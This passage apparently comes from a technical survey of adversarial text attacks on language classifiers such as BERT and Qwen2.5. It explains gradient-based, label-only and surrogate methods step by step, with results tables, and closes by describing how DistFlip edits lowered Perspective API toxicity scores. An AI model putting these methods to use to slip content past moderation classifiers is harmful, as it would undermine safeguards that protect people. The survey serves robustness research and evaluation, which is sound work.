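Drawing a token at random from these probabilities would produce a real text, but it would also block the gradient, because a draw jumps from one token to another with no slope in between. GBDA therefore uses a smooth imitation of a random draw called Gumbel-softmax. It adds a random number g_ij to each entry, divides by a temperature T and applies the softmax again:

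π̃_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T).

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property: the token with the largest sum Θ_ij + g_ij is token j with exactly the probability π_ij. Here is one draw for the position of "dull", with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Probability | Random number | Share at T = 1 | Share at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
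| dull | 60% | 0.2 | 34% | 0.2% |
| bleak | 30% | 1.5 | 62% | 99.8% |
| slow | 10% | −0.3 | 3% | 0.0% |

"Bleak" has the largest share in this draw. At the lower temperature, it has almost all of the weight, but the shares still change smoothly when Θ changes. The target model then receives a mixed embedding, the average of all token embeddings weighted by their shares.

The random numbers also help with rounding. In the earlier example, when a distribution gives "bleak" and "slow" 50% each and the temperature is low, most draws are close to one word or the other and have a margin near 3. The optimiser is therefore unlikely to settle on that even split.

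GBDA lowers the sum of three terms, averaged over the draws:

loss = margin term + λ_lm × fluency term + λ_sim × similarity term.

- The margin term is max(margin + κ, 0). It reaches zero once the model is wrong by at least κ, which Guo and colleagues set between 3 and 10.
- The fluency term measures how improbable a language model finds each token after the ones before it.
- The similarity term is 1 minus BERTScore. BERTScore matches each token of the original with the most similar token of the edited text, using vectors that depend on the surrounding words, and gives rarer words more weight.

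The weights λ_lm and λ_sim set how much each term counts. All three terms have gradients, so the optimiser can trade a little fluency for a more confident mistake, or the reverse. TextFooler's filters, by contrast, can only accept or reject a candidate.

The optimiser runs for 100 rounds with ten draws in each. This takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the target, roughly the computation of 3,000 queries. The fluency and similarity terms need further passes through a language model. GBDA then draws up to 100 texts of ordinary tokens from the final probabilities and stops at the first one that fools the target.

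The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers before and after the attack, on 1,000 texts from each dataset. XLM is a multilingual model.

| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (article topics) | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
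| IMDB (reviews) | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

On MultiNLI, an entailment dataset, accuracy fell from between 76% and 85% to between 1% and 14%.

The fluency term visibly changes GBDA's output. In a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, GBDA with the fluency term changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and the second "Turkey" to "Barcelona". Without the term, it produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

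The similarity term is less reliable. One of the three entailment examples that Guo and colleagues print starts with a sentence about official limits on pesticides in water. The second sentence, "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water", contradicts it. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the classifier's output changed from contradiction to entailment. Most readers would probably agree that the new sentence no longer contradicts the first, so the new output is hardly an error. Guo and colleagues did not ask people to label the edited texts, so it is unclear how many of the successful attacks also changed the correct label.

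The optimised tokens can change when they are converted to text and tokenised again. For example, GBDA may choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", but the model's tokeniser may split the resulting word, "juicy", into "juic" and "y", which have different embeddings. Guo and colleagues found such mismatches in about 2% of tokens. They retokenised every text before measuring accuracy, so their figures account for the mismatches. Measuring success directly on the optimised tokens may overstate it.

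GBDA can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, and its matrix grows with the text, reaching about six million numbers for a 200-token review. The fluency term also requires a language model with the same vocabulary as the target, and Guo and colleagues had to train one for BERT. Another team skipped tests on RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, because the published software had no matching language model for them. However, a tester can draw any number of texts from the finished matrix and also try them on a different model that returns only labels.

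### TextGrad: separating where from what

That other team was Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*. Their method needs far fewer numbers because it considers only a short list of replacements for each position and treats the choice of position as a separate question. It has two sets of variables:

- z_i, between 0 and 1, is the probability of editing position i. The sum of all the z_i may not exceed a limit k, usually a quarter of the words.
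- u_ij, also between 0 and 1, is the probability of choosing candidate j if position i changes. For each position, these probabilities add up to 1.

If only the four content words of the example sentence can change and each has 50 candidates, TextGrad has 4 + 4 × 50 = 204 variables, against GBDA's 240,000. It works as follows:

1. A masked language model reads the original text and proposes 50 candidates for each position, as in BERT-Attack. TextGrad drops function words, fragments of words and any antonyms listed in WordNet.
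2. TextGrad draws 20 edited texts, using the current values of z and u as probabilities.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss for each of the 20 texts and averages the results.
4. It moves z and u against the average gradient and brings them back within their limits.
5. After 20 rounds of steps 2 to 4, it draws 20 final texts. Of those that fool the target, it returns the one with the lowest perplexity. If none does, it starts again from different values, up to ten times.

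For step 4, suppose the limit is one edit and a gradient step has left "dull" at 0.9, "poor" at 0.7, "acting" at 0.1 and "plot" at 0. These add up to 1.7, so TextGrad subtracts the same amount from each and sets negative values to zero. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.6 for "dull", 0.4 for "poor" and 0 for the others, which adds up to 1.

The loss combines the margin with a fluency term. The margin term drops to zero once the label changes, and the optimiser then works only on fluency. The fluency term adds up how much less probable each replacement is than the original word. Because it scores replacements one by one, it can miss two that read badly together, although selecting by perplexity in step 5 should catch some of these.

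The texts in step 2 contain only real tokens, so TextGrad never measures its loss on a mixed embedding. Both random draws and restarts helped in tests on BERT. TextGrad succeeded on 93.5% of film-review sentences, compared with 90.3% without restarts and 78.3% without restarts or random draws. On news articles, the corresponding rates were 74.5%, 68.9% and 54.2%.

The limit on edits affects the success rate even more. On the film-review sentences, TextGrad's success rate was 31.6% when it could change up to 5% of the words, 56.8% at 10% and 93.5% at 25%. In nearly all of Hou and colleagues' tests, TextGrad had a higher success rate than the other methods.

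Hou and colleagues also asked four people to label 100 of TextGrad's successful film-review texts. Their answers matched the original label 43.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two labels. If that share holds for all the successes, TextGrad found valid adversarial texts for about 41% of the sentences, not 93.5%. The antonym filter evidently does not prevent replacements that change a review's verdict.

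### PEZ: measuring the gradient at the nearest token

TextGrad avoids mixed embeddings by drawing random texts. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid them by rounding in every round without throwing away the unrounded point. They call their method PEZ. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the real token nearest to the current point.
2. Compute the gradient at that token.
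3. Apply the gradient to the current point, not to the token.

A simple example shows why the last step matters. Suppose "dull" is at 0 on a line, "tedious" is at 1, and each gradient step computed at "dull" moves 0.2 towards "tedious". A method that rounds after every step and continues from the rounded token keeps moving to 0.2 and returning to 0. PEZ keeps the unrounded position, so it moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. The nearest token is now "tedious", so PEZ computes the next gradient there.

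PEZ may fail to find a solution, even though it does not accept a mix of words as one. In the example of "bleak" and "slow", the gradient at each word points towards the other, so PEZ would alternate between the two words, neither of which changes the label.

Wen and colleagues built PEZ to find useful prompts rather than adversarial text. They searched for ten tokens that, placed before a film review, would help GPT-2 Large classify it. Accuracy was 80.8% without the extra tokens and about 88% with those from PEZ. Two methods that round after every step and continue from the rounded prompt reached 87.6% and 88.3%, so PEZ had no clear advantage on this task, though it did about two points better on news topics. An optimised prompt that was never converted back to tokens reached 93.4%, so the restriction to real tokens lowered accuracy by about five points.

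A tester can use the same procedure to search for adversarial insertions by reversing the loss. Wen and colleagues' results don't show how well this would work, because lowering a model's accuracy may be easier or harder than raising it.

### MANGO: rounding one token at a time

The methods so far all turn the whole text into tokens in one go at the end. Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, argue that the rounding errors at the different positions add up, and that a method should correct for each error before making the next. Their method, MANGO, uses GBDA's loss and its mixed embeddings but leaves out the random numbers. After 100 steps of ordinary gradient descent, it does the following:

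1. Pick the position whose probabilities are spread most evenly over the tokens.
2. Choose up to five candidate tokens for it. A candidate ranks higher if it already has a high probability and if the jump to it points in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Compute the actual loss with each candidate in place and fix the best one for good.
4. Optimise the remaining positions again to make up for the damage, with half as many steps as last time.
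5. Repeat until every position holds a real token.

Step 1 starts with the most evenly spread position because rounding it is likely to do the most damage, and early in the process many other positions can still adjust. On ten film reviews, Gaiński and Bałazy compared this order with one that starts where the choice is clearest, and theirs reached a lower final loss.

The table gives BERT's accuracy after attacks with MANGO, GBDA and a simple version that rounds every position at once. All three attacks lower the same loss.

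| Texts | Before the attack | Rounding all at once | GBDA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 99.6% | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| IMDB | 98.2% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Yelp | 99.9% | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| MultiNLI, editing the first sentence | 94.7% | 31.6% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| MultiNLI, editing the second sentence | 94.7% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The simple version shows the rounding problem most clearly. On a sample of nine IMDB reviews, it reached the lowest loss of the three methods during optimisation, but its loss rose sharply with rounding. GBDA's loss did not fall as far and rose much less. MANGO's loss rose slightly each time the method fixed a token, then fell again, and ended lowest of the three.

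The gap between the simple version and GBDA isn't entirely due to rounding, because GBDA can test up to 100 finished texts while the simple version produces only one. MANGO also produces only one, so its lead over the simple version is better evidence that rounding step by step helps. The amount of extra computation depends on the length of the text. On news articles, MANGO ran the target about 500 times per text and GBDA about 1,100 times, but on IMDB reviews MANGO needed about 1,650 runs.

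GBDA left BERT with 12.9% accuracy on AG News in Gaiński and Bałazy's tests, compared with 2.5% in the original GBDA paper by Guo and colleagues. Gaiński and Bałazy attacked texts from BERT's training data, which they consider harder targets, and used nearly the same settings for every dataset, whereas Guo and colleagues tuned theirs.

In many of MANGO's successes, the classifier may not have made an error. Gaiński and Bałazy print four of MANGO's texts, drawn at random from those that scored above 0.9 for similarity to the original and that two other methods had also edited successfully. In one, the first sentence describes houses full of embroidery, and MANGO changed the second from "there is no embroidery in the houses" to "there is no erosion in the ruins". The classifier switched from contradiction to neutral, which is correct for the new sentence. In another, a report on Brazil's bankruptcy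 reform became one about golf reform and election laws, and the classifier moved it from business to world news. Four texts are too few to estimate how common such cases are.

### Perturbing embeddings without returning to words

Rounding is only necessary if someone needs the text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used perturbed embeddings purely to train better classifiers. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of a training text, they shift the embeddings by

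r = ε g / ‖g‖,

a step of fixed length ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The classifier then learns to give the correct label with and without the shift. Miyato and colleagues first rescale the embeddings, since the classifier could otherwise make the shift harmless by learning very large ones.

A variant called virtual adversarial training uses the shift that most changes the classifier's own prediction. This requires no correct label, so the classifier can also learn from unlabelled texts. The method lowered the error rate on IMDB reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random shifts of a comparable size helped less, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the gradient and hardly raises the loss.

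Miyato and colleagues did not propose this training as a defence, since an attacker presumably cannot access the embeddings. Later researchers used similar training to make models robust, taking several small steps instead of one. Hou and colleagues tested two such methods, PGD-AT and FreeLB, against real edited texts. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences after different kinds of training.

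| Training | Unedited texts | Under TextFooler | Under TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| PGD-AT (shifted embeddings) | 92.3% | 23.7% | 10.2% |
| FreeLB (shifted embeddings) | 93.5% | 26.2% | 7.3% |
| On TextFooler's texts | 88.2% | 49.7% | 16.0% |
| On TextGrad's texts | 80.4% | 33.9% | 50.6% |

Training on shifted embeddings barely lowers accuracy on ordinary texts but gives little protection against word substitution. One likely reason is that a real substitution replaces a token's embedding with another token's, which can be much further away than the small shifts used in training. Training on edited texts protects better, mostly against the method that made the edits, but lowers accuracy on ordinary texts. Part of the 13-point loss in the last row may come from wrong labels, since people disagreed with the original label for more than half of the TextGrad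 texts they checked.

A robustness figure for shifted embeddings therefore describes how the model behaves at points that no typed input can produce. It can still measure the model's sensitivity. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses GBDA's mixed embeddings for this purpose, without the random numbers, because it needs only the rate at which the model's output changes, not a set of texts.

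### Searching the latent space of a generator

Some methods search a continuous space that belongs to a separate text generator rather than the target model. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator that turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter that turns a sentence into such a list. Each list is a point in the generator's latent space, and the generator can turn any point into a sentence, so the method doesn't need to round points to the nearest words.

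The search uses only the target's labels, not its gradients. It converts the original sentence into its 100 numbers, draws 100 random points within a distance of 0.01, generates a sentence from each and queries the target with them. If no label changes, it widens the distance by another 0.01 and tries again. When several sentences succeed, it keeps the one whose point is closest to the original. This takes many queries, about 2,600 to reach a distance of 0.26. A version that starts with a wide range and then narrows it was about four times as fast.

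Zhao and colleagues trained the generator on the sentences of SNLI and attacked three entailment classifiers by changing the second sentence of each pair. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man grilling and the second is "The man is walking his dog". Replacing the second sentence with "The man is walking by the dog" changed the simplest classifier's answer, but the most accurate classifier's answer changed only with "A man is winning a race", which is fluent but has little to do with the original.

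The search generally had to go further to fool more accurate classifiers. The average distance to a successful sentence was 0.12 for the simplest classifier, which had a test accuracy of 62%, and 0.26 for the best, which had 89%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using this distance to compare models when no labelled data are available. In a small study with 20 pairs, people judged 78% of the sentences that fooled the best classifier to be grammatical, but only 58% to be similar to the original. For a weaker classifier, the figures were 86% and 81%. The generator therefore keeps sentences fairly fluent, but there is less reason to assume that the correct label still applies when the search has to go further.

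Newer attacks use diffusion models, which turn random noise into text through many small corrections. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), most diffusion-based text attacks work on continuous embeddings, because an attacker can then compute gradients through the generator. These methods still have to choose tokens at the end, and one does so with Gumbel-softmax, as GBDA does.

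## Attacking with labels only or without any queries

A search like TextFooler's needs scores to guide it, so most label-only methods first change the text with little regard for quality until the label changes, then undo as much of the damage as they can while keeping the label wrong. Other methods develop the text almost entirely on the tester's own models and send the target only a few finished texts, or just one.

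### Breaking the text, then repairing it

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, proceed in three steps:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes or 30% of the words are different. The synonyms come from the same adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses.
2. Put each original word back on its own and query the target. Rank the restorations that leave the label wrong by how similar they make the text to the original. Then make them in that order, stopping before the correct label returns.
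3. Improve the remaining replacements with a genetic search.

Suppose the random replacements turn the example sentence into "The storyline was drab and the acting poor", which the classifier labels positive. Restoring "plot" leaves the label positive, so the attack keeps "plot". Restoring "dull" makes the label negative again, so the attack keeps "drab". In the third step, the attack tries other synonyms for "dull" and keeps the one that makes the sentence most similar to the original while still fooling the classifier.

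The genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues favours texts with a higher score for the wrong label. Maheshwary and colleagues have no scores, but the model already misclassifies every text in their population, so they favour the texts most similar to the original. The table shows how much each step contributes when the target is BERT. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the two texts.

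| After which step | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | SNLI: words changed | SNLI: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 20.1% | 0.60 | 34.6% | 0.22 |
| Restoring words | 6.0% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| Genetic search | 3.1% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 0.45 |

On IMDB reviews, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 1.1%, while TextFooler lowered it to 13.6% and changed about twice as many words. It is surprising that a method with less information does better, and the likely reason is the number of queries. Maheshwary and colleagues give no query counts, but their settings imply an upper limit. The search may revise each replaced position 25 times, at up to 51 queries a time, and it creates 29 new texts in each of up to 100 generations. For a review with six replaced words, that allows

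6 × 25 × 51 + 29 × 100 = 10,550 queries,

about nine times TextFooler's average. The search may often stop well short of this limit.

When people labelled a sample of the edited texts, 96% of the IMDB reviews and 92% of the SNLI pairs kept their original label. Guo and colleagues later ran the same method with a limit of 700 queries per IMDB review. It changed 19.9% of the words, and volunteers gave the original label only 64.4% of the time, so the 96% applies only to the original settings. The query limit is probably not the only cause of the difference. Replacing and restoring 30% of the words in a 215-word review takes about 200 queries, so 700 should be enough to reduce the changes to about 6% of the words. Guo and colleagues may have started from more heavily edited texts, since they state no limit on the number of replacements.

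### Estimating a direction from labels

LeapAttack, a method from 2022, also starts from a text that fools the model, but it tries to learn more from each query by estimating which direction in embedding space leads towards the wrong label. This is possible close to the boundary between two labels, where a small change can tip the answer either way. The general technique is to try several random shifts u₁ to u_n and average them,

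direction ≈ (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + s_n u_n) / n,

where s is +1 if the label after the shift is wrong and −1 if it is correct. Here are four shifts to the embedding of one word, again with only two numbers per embedding:

| Shift | Label after the shift | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Wrong | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Correct | (0, −1) |
| (−1, 0) | Correct | (1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | Wrong | (0, −1) |

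The average is (0.5, −0.5), so the wrong label lies towards larger values of the first number and smaller values of the second. Far from the boundary, all the shifts would give the same label, so we could learn nothing about the model from the average.

The target model accepts only text, so the tester has to turn each shifted embedding into a real word before querying. LeapAttack therefore switches between word substitutions and continuous vectors, and it uses the estimated direction to choose positions and synonyms together. Estimating the direction well takes many queries because real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a few dozen labels give only a rough estimate.

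### Looking for the words that hold the label in place

A text full of random synonyms can be a long way from the original, and repairing it takes many queries. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text instead. They look for a small set of words S that keeps the label stable, which they measure by

p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when the words outside S change at random.

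If hiding other words almost never changes the label as long as "dull" and "poor" are present, those two are the pivot words. The method adds words to this set one at a time until its estimate of p_S passes 85%, then replaces the pivot words with synonyms.

Measuring p_S accurately for every possible set would use up the query budget, so Liang and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines in few plays. Their algorithm gives more queries to the sets that matter most to the decision, and this stage may use up to 80% of the budget. With the paper's settings, the algorithm is mathematically guaranteed only to choose, with a probability of at least 15%, a set whose p_S is within 0.9 of the best available. Since p_S always lies between 0 and 1, this guarantee is very weak, and the case for the method rests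 on its experiments.

With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack fooled BERT on 47.5% of short film reviews, changing 5.9% of the words, and on 9.7% of Yelp reviews, changing 1.0%. The best of seven older label-only methods reached 41.3% on the film reviews and 9.7% on Yelp. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot words at random, the success rate against a small recurrent network fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on film reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. Identifying the right words therefore helps, but most of the attack's success doesn't depend on it.

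The similarity scores are too close to distinguish the methods. On Yelp, PivotAttack's texts scored 99.5% and those of five older methods scored 99.3% or 99.4%. This is expected, since every method changes only a few words in a long review.

Some of the success rates on newer models are less impressive than they look. PivotAttack succeeded on 93.5% of questions from Yahoo Answers against Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, not trained for the task. But the model put only 23.7% of the unedited questions in the right category out of ten. A model this inaccurate probably has little confidence in its correct answers, so almost any edit may change them. After training for the task, Qwen2.5 classified 64.0% of the questions correctly, and the attack succeeded on 46.2% of those.

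### Rejecting weak candidates before querying them

LBA, the method of Guo and colleagues, starts from randomly replaced words like the older methods but repairs the text differently. It repeatedly picks one of the replaced positions at random and proposes another synonym for it. Before using a query, it calculates a probability of accepting the proposal from two things:

- how often changes at that position have appeared in texts that fooled the target;
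- how good the new text is, judged by its similarity to the original, the share of changed words, its grammar and its perplexity.

The tester can compute both without the target, so a rejected proposal uses no queries. LBA sometimes accepts a weaker proposal, which lets it escape a poor early choice, and it can later return to any replaced position. However, it never edits a word that was unchanged in its starting text, so it cannot find combinations that require changing such a word.

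The table shows LBA's results against BERT. The last column gives the highest similarity among four older label-only methods.

| Texts | Queries | Success | Words changed by LBA | Similarity, LBA | Similarity, best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 0.848 | 0.794 |
| Short film reviews | 100 | 93.6% | 12.4% | 0.869 | 0.854 |
| Short film reviews | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 0.874 | 0.874 |
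| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 0.973 | 0.903 |
| IMDB | 700 | 88.8% | 3.9% | 0.975 | 0.937 |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 0.977 | 0.945 |

All five label-only methods have the same success rate because Guo and colleagues gave them the same starting procedure. An attack succeeds once a random replacement changes the label, and the remaining queries only improve the text. LBA therefore produces better texts than the older methods but no more successes. On short reviews, it no longer leads in similarity at 150 queries, but it still changes fewer words, 12.1% against 14.4% for the best older method.

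Ten volunteers labelled edited texts from the middle query budgets. They gave the original label to 70.4% of LBA's short reviews and 90.6% of its IMDB reviews, compared with 67.5% and 88.6% for the best older method on each. LBA's edits changed BERT's label for 93.6% of the short reviews that BERT had classified correctly. If the 70.4% holds for all these successes, LBA found valid adversarial texts for about 66% of those correctly classified reviews. GPT-4o gave the correct label to 91.5% of the unedited short reviews but only 66.2% of those LBA had edited with 50 queries, so the difficulty of the original reviews does not explain the gap.

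The synonyms can also be strange. In a restaurant review that fooled Llama 2, "top notch" became "top buttocks". Most readers would still take the review as positive because the rest is full of praise, but they would notice the edit.

### Running several attacks in a row

Different attacks succeed on different texts, so *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs three existing label-only attacks one after another. Each attack starts from the original text and can use what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The chain stops at the first text that fools the target, changes at most 10% of the words and has a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original.

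Chen and colleagues chose the chain by testing candidates on 100 film reviews with BERT, looking for a high success rate with few changed words. They then used the chosen chain on all other models and datasets. Seven attacks form only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains of three, so a tester with a similar set of attacks could try them all. Chen and colleagues considered that impractical and used a genetic algorithm, which can require more than 300 tests with a population of 30 over ten generations.

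Against a version of Qwen2.5 trained for each task, the chain succeeded on 42.0% of short film reviews, 41.2% of news articles, 56.5% of Yahoo questions and 64.2% of Yelp reviews. HQA-Attack, the best single attack, succeeded on 37.5%, 40.4%, 55.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

The smallest of these gains could be noise. Chen and colleagues also tested a chain of the three attacks that did best on their own, starting with HQA-Attack. Since HQA-Attack has the full budget when it goes first, this chain should succeed at least as often as HQA-Attack alone. On Yahoo questions it succeeded 49.5% of the time, about six points below HQA-Attack alone. Random variation or some difference in set-up can therefore shift these rates by more than the searched chain's 0.7-point lead over HQA-Attack on the same questions.

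A text that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another, so testing a model with only one attack probably overstates its robustness.

### One attack, three success rates

Several of these papers use LeapAttack for comparison, so we can see how much the set-up matters. The table gives its success rate against BERT on the same collection of short film reviews, with 100 queries each. One row comes from *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

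| Study | Limit on the change to the text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Starts at 10% of words, looser while queries remain | 37.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 15% | 63.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | None stated | 93.6% |

The three studies used different copies of BERT, but the limit on changes is the most obvious explanation for the spread in their results. In Liang and colleagues' study, LeapAttack changed an average of 5.0% of the words in successful texts, compared with 17.0% in Guo and colleagues' study.

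The query budget matters just as much on long texts. Against Qwen2.5 trained to classify Yelp reviews, LeapAttack succeeded on 3.4% of reviews with 100 queries (tested by Liang and colleagues) and 58.8% with 1,000 (tested by Chen and colleagues). On short film reviews, the corresponding rates were 25.1% and 35.4%. A Yelp review averages 133 words, so 100 queries are too few to test each word once. A label-only success rate is hard to interpret without knowing both the query budget and the limit on changes.

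### Building the candidates offline

All the methods described so far adapt to the target's answers. In *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models*, Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul (2021) prepare up to 20 edited versions of each text without querying the target, and can then use the same versions against any number of models.

They first train a small network of their own on fewer than 10,000 labelled texts from each task. It learns to classify the texts and to predict their words. An attention mechanism gives each word a weight in the classification, and the design pushes most of these weights to zero. The network then helps to build the candidates:

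1. Take the three words with the highest weights.
2. Find up to 25 synonyms for each in the adjusted embeddings, and drop those with a different part of speech or a cosine similarity below 0.5.
3. Draw 600 random combinations of these synonyms.
4. Keep the 350 texts with the lowest perplexity according to the network.
5. Of these, keep the 20 most similar to the original, provided that they reach a minimum similarity.

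Step 4 favours texts that resemble the task's own data, because the network was trained to predict words in that data. The method's main assumption is that the tester has labelled texts similar to those the target was trained on.

Chauhan and colleagues compared the method with TextFooler, limiting both to 20 candidate texts per original. The table shows the drop in BERT's accuracy in percentage points. The average counts every candidate separately, while the best-candidate figure counts an attack as successful if any of the 20 fools the model.

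| Task | Average, offline candidates | Average, TextFooler | Best candidate, offline | Best candidate, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 21.07 | 1.21 | 56.70 | 26.58 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 5.97 | 0.90 | 23.55 | 5.51 |
| QQP (matching questions) | 6.84 | 1.04 | 29.90 | 23.68 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5.01 | 0.83 | 13.62 | 6.35 |

On MNLI, the offline method looks 17 times as effective as TextFooler when judged by the averages, but only about twice as effective when judged by the best candidates. The best-candidate figures are the fairer comparison because the offline candidates are all finished attempts, whereas most of the texts TextFooler tries are intermediate steps in a greedy search, with one or two words changed. TextFooler stops once it succeeds, so if its twentieth text fools the model, the attack has worked, but the average counts 19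 failures and one success.

Even the best-candidate comparison puts TextFooler at a disadvantage because it allows only 20 queries, far fewer than TextFooler normally uses. The second sentence of an MNLI pair has about ten words, so ranking them uses about half of those queries.

The averages measure the effect of an attack when the tester can submit only one text and gets no feedback. A randomly chosen offline candidate lowers BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 82.7% to about 61.6%, and on SST-2 from 92.1% to about 86.2%. To achieve the larger drops, the tester needs up to 20 queries to find out which candidate works.

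Chauhan and colleagues tested their method with randomly chosen words in place of those chosen by attention, keeping the other steps the same. The best candidates still lowered the accuracy of XLNet, a model similar in size to BERT, by 43.86 points on MNLI, compared with 56.40 for the full method and 26.90 for TextFooler. Much of the advantage over TextFooler therefore comes from using all 20 queries on texts with several words already changed.

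Three judges also labelled a random candidate for each of 200 texts per task, whether or not it had fooled a model. They disagreed with the original label for about 13% of the edited SST-2 sentences and 20% of the edited MNLI pairs. BERT's accuracy fell on average by 6 points on SST-2 and 21 points on MNLI, so changed labels could account for most or all of the drop. People disagree with some labels on unedited texts too, so the share of the drop due to changed labels is probably smaller.

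The paper's examples show how this can happen. In one, "This is so bad" becomes "This is so wicked", and all the models tested change their prediction from negative to positive. Since "wicked" is also slang for excellent, positive is a reasonable answer. In another, the question asks who was a football game's leading rusher, and the edited sentence names its "leading shredder". The models then classify the sentence as not answering the question, which may well be correct.

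### Attacking several surrogates at once

With surrogates, a tester can run a full search and still send the target only the results. Liu and colleagues use four surrogates at once, so that the edits do not depend on the peculiarities of one model. To attack BERT, for instance, they use its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa and two smaller networks of other types. Their search lowers a weighted sum of the surrogates' margins,

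δ = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + w₄m₄,

where m is the probability that a surrogate gives the correct label minus the highest probability it gives any other. Nobody knows in advance which surrogate most resembles the target, so SEP-Attack repeats the search with four different sets of weights. It chooses these with a method that recommendation systems use to avoid offering several near-identical items.

For each set of weights, the search does the following ten times:

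1. Rank the words by how much deleting each one lowers δ.
2. Replace words with the synonyms that lower δ most, until the change reaches 20%.
3. Put back the original words that matter least, until the change is below 15%.

Going over the limit and then getting back under it makes the method less dependent on the ranking, because the method can restore a word that turns out not to matter. The four sets of weights and ten rounds produce up to 40 candidates.

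SEP-Attack then sends the target the ten candidates that seem most likely to transfer. To find them, it swaps a few of each candidate's changed words for other synonyms and checks whether the surrogates still make mistakes. A candidate that works only with one exact wording probably depends on a quirk of the surrogates.

At least one of SEP-Attack's ten texts fooled BERT on 70.2% of short film reviews, 58.8% of news articles, 93.0% of Yelp reviews and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. With 100 queries, LeapAttack's success rates on the same datasets were 63.1%, 30.4%, 31.7% and 26.1%, respectively. In a test on 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack's success rate was 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud's sentiment service and 75.3% against Google Cloud's.

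The features the paper emphasises contribute little. Using random weights only reduced the success rate on news articles from 58.8% to 57.3%, and leaving out the final selection reduced it to 58.4%. The gains on Yelp are hard to judge because the paper reports the full method's success rate as 93.0% in its main results but 99.1% in this comparison. The method's success seems to come mostly from searching thoroughly on several surrogates and allowing many changes.

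A 15% limit allows about 32 changed words in an average IMDB review. Liu and colleagues don't report a similarity score or a check by human readers, so it is unclear how many of the successful texts kept their correct label. LBA changed a similar share of the words in short film reviews, and people gave the changed reviews the original label only about 70% of the time.

### Borrowing a surrogate's gradients

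SEP-Attack needs only scores from its surrogates, but a tester who controls a surrogate also has access to its gradients. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate a gradient-based attack.

DistFlip is a network trained to predict from a comment which character HotFlip would change and what it would put there. To produce the training data, a surrogate was first trained to recognise toxic comments, using 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. HotFlip then altered the 13,815 toxic ones, one character at a time, until the surrogate gave "toxic" a probability below 15%. Each change became a training example for DistFlip.

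DistFlip needs no gradients once it is trained. Its best version needed an average of 5.05 character changes to fool the surrogate, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten, but ran about 39 times as fast. Random changes took 56. Gil and colleagues then tested DistFlip on Perspective API without using the service's scores to guide the edits. They edited 136 toxic comments until the surrogate no longer classified them as toxic, and compared Perspective's scores before and after.

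The average toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments dropped below 0.7, where Perspective's toxic range starts. That 42% includes comments scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, which Perspective classifies as uncertain rather than harmless.

The edits hardly changed how people rated the comments. Annotators rated 89.8% of the original toxic comments as toxic and 87.6% of the edited ones, although the edited comments in this check came from a slightly weaker version of DistFlip. A rude word with one wrong letter is still easy to recognise, so these edits are much less likely than synonym swaps to change the correct label.

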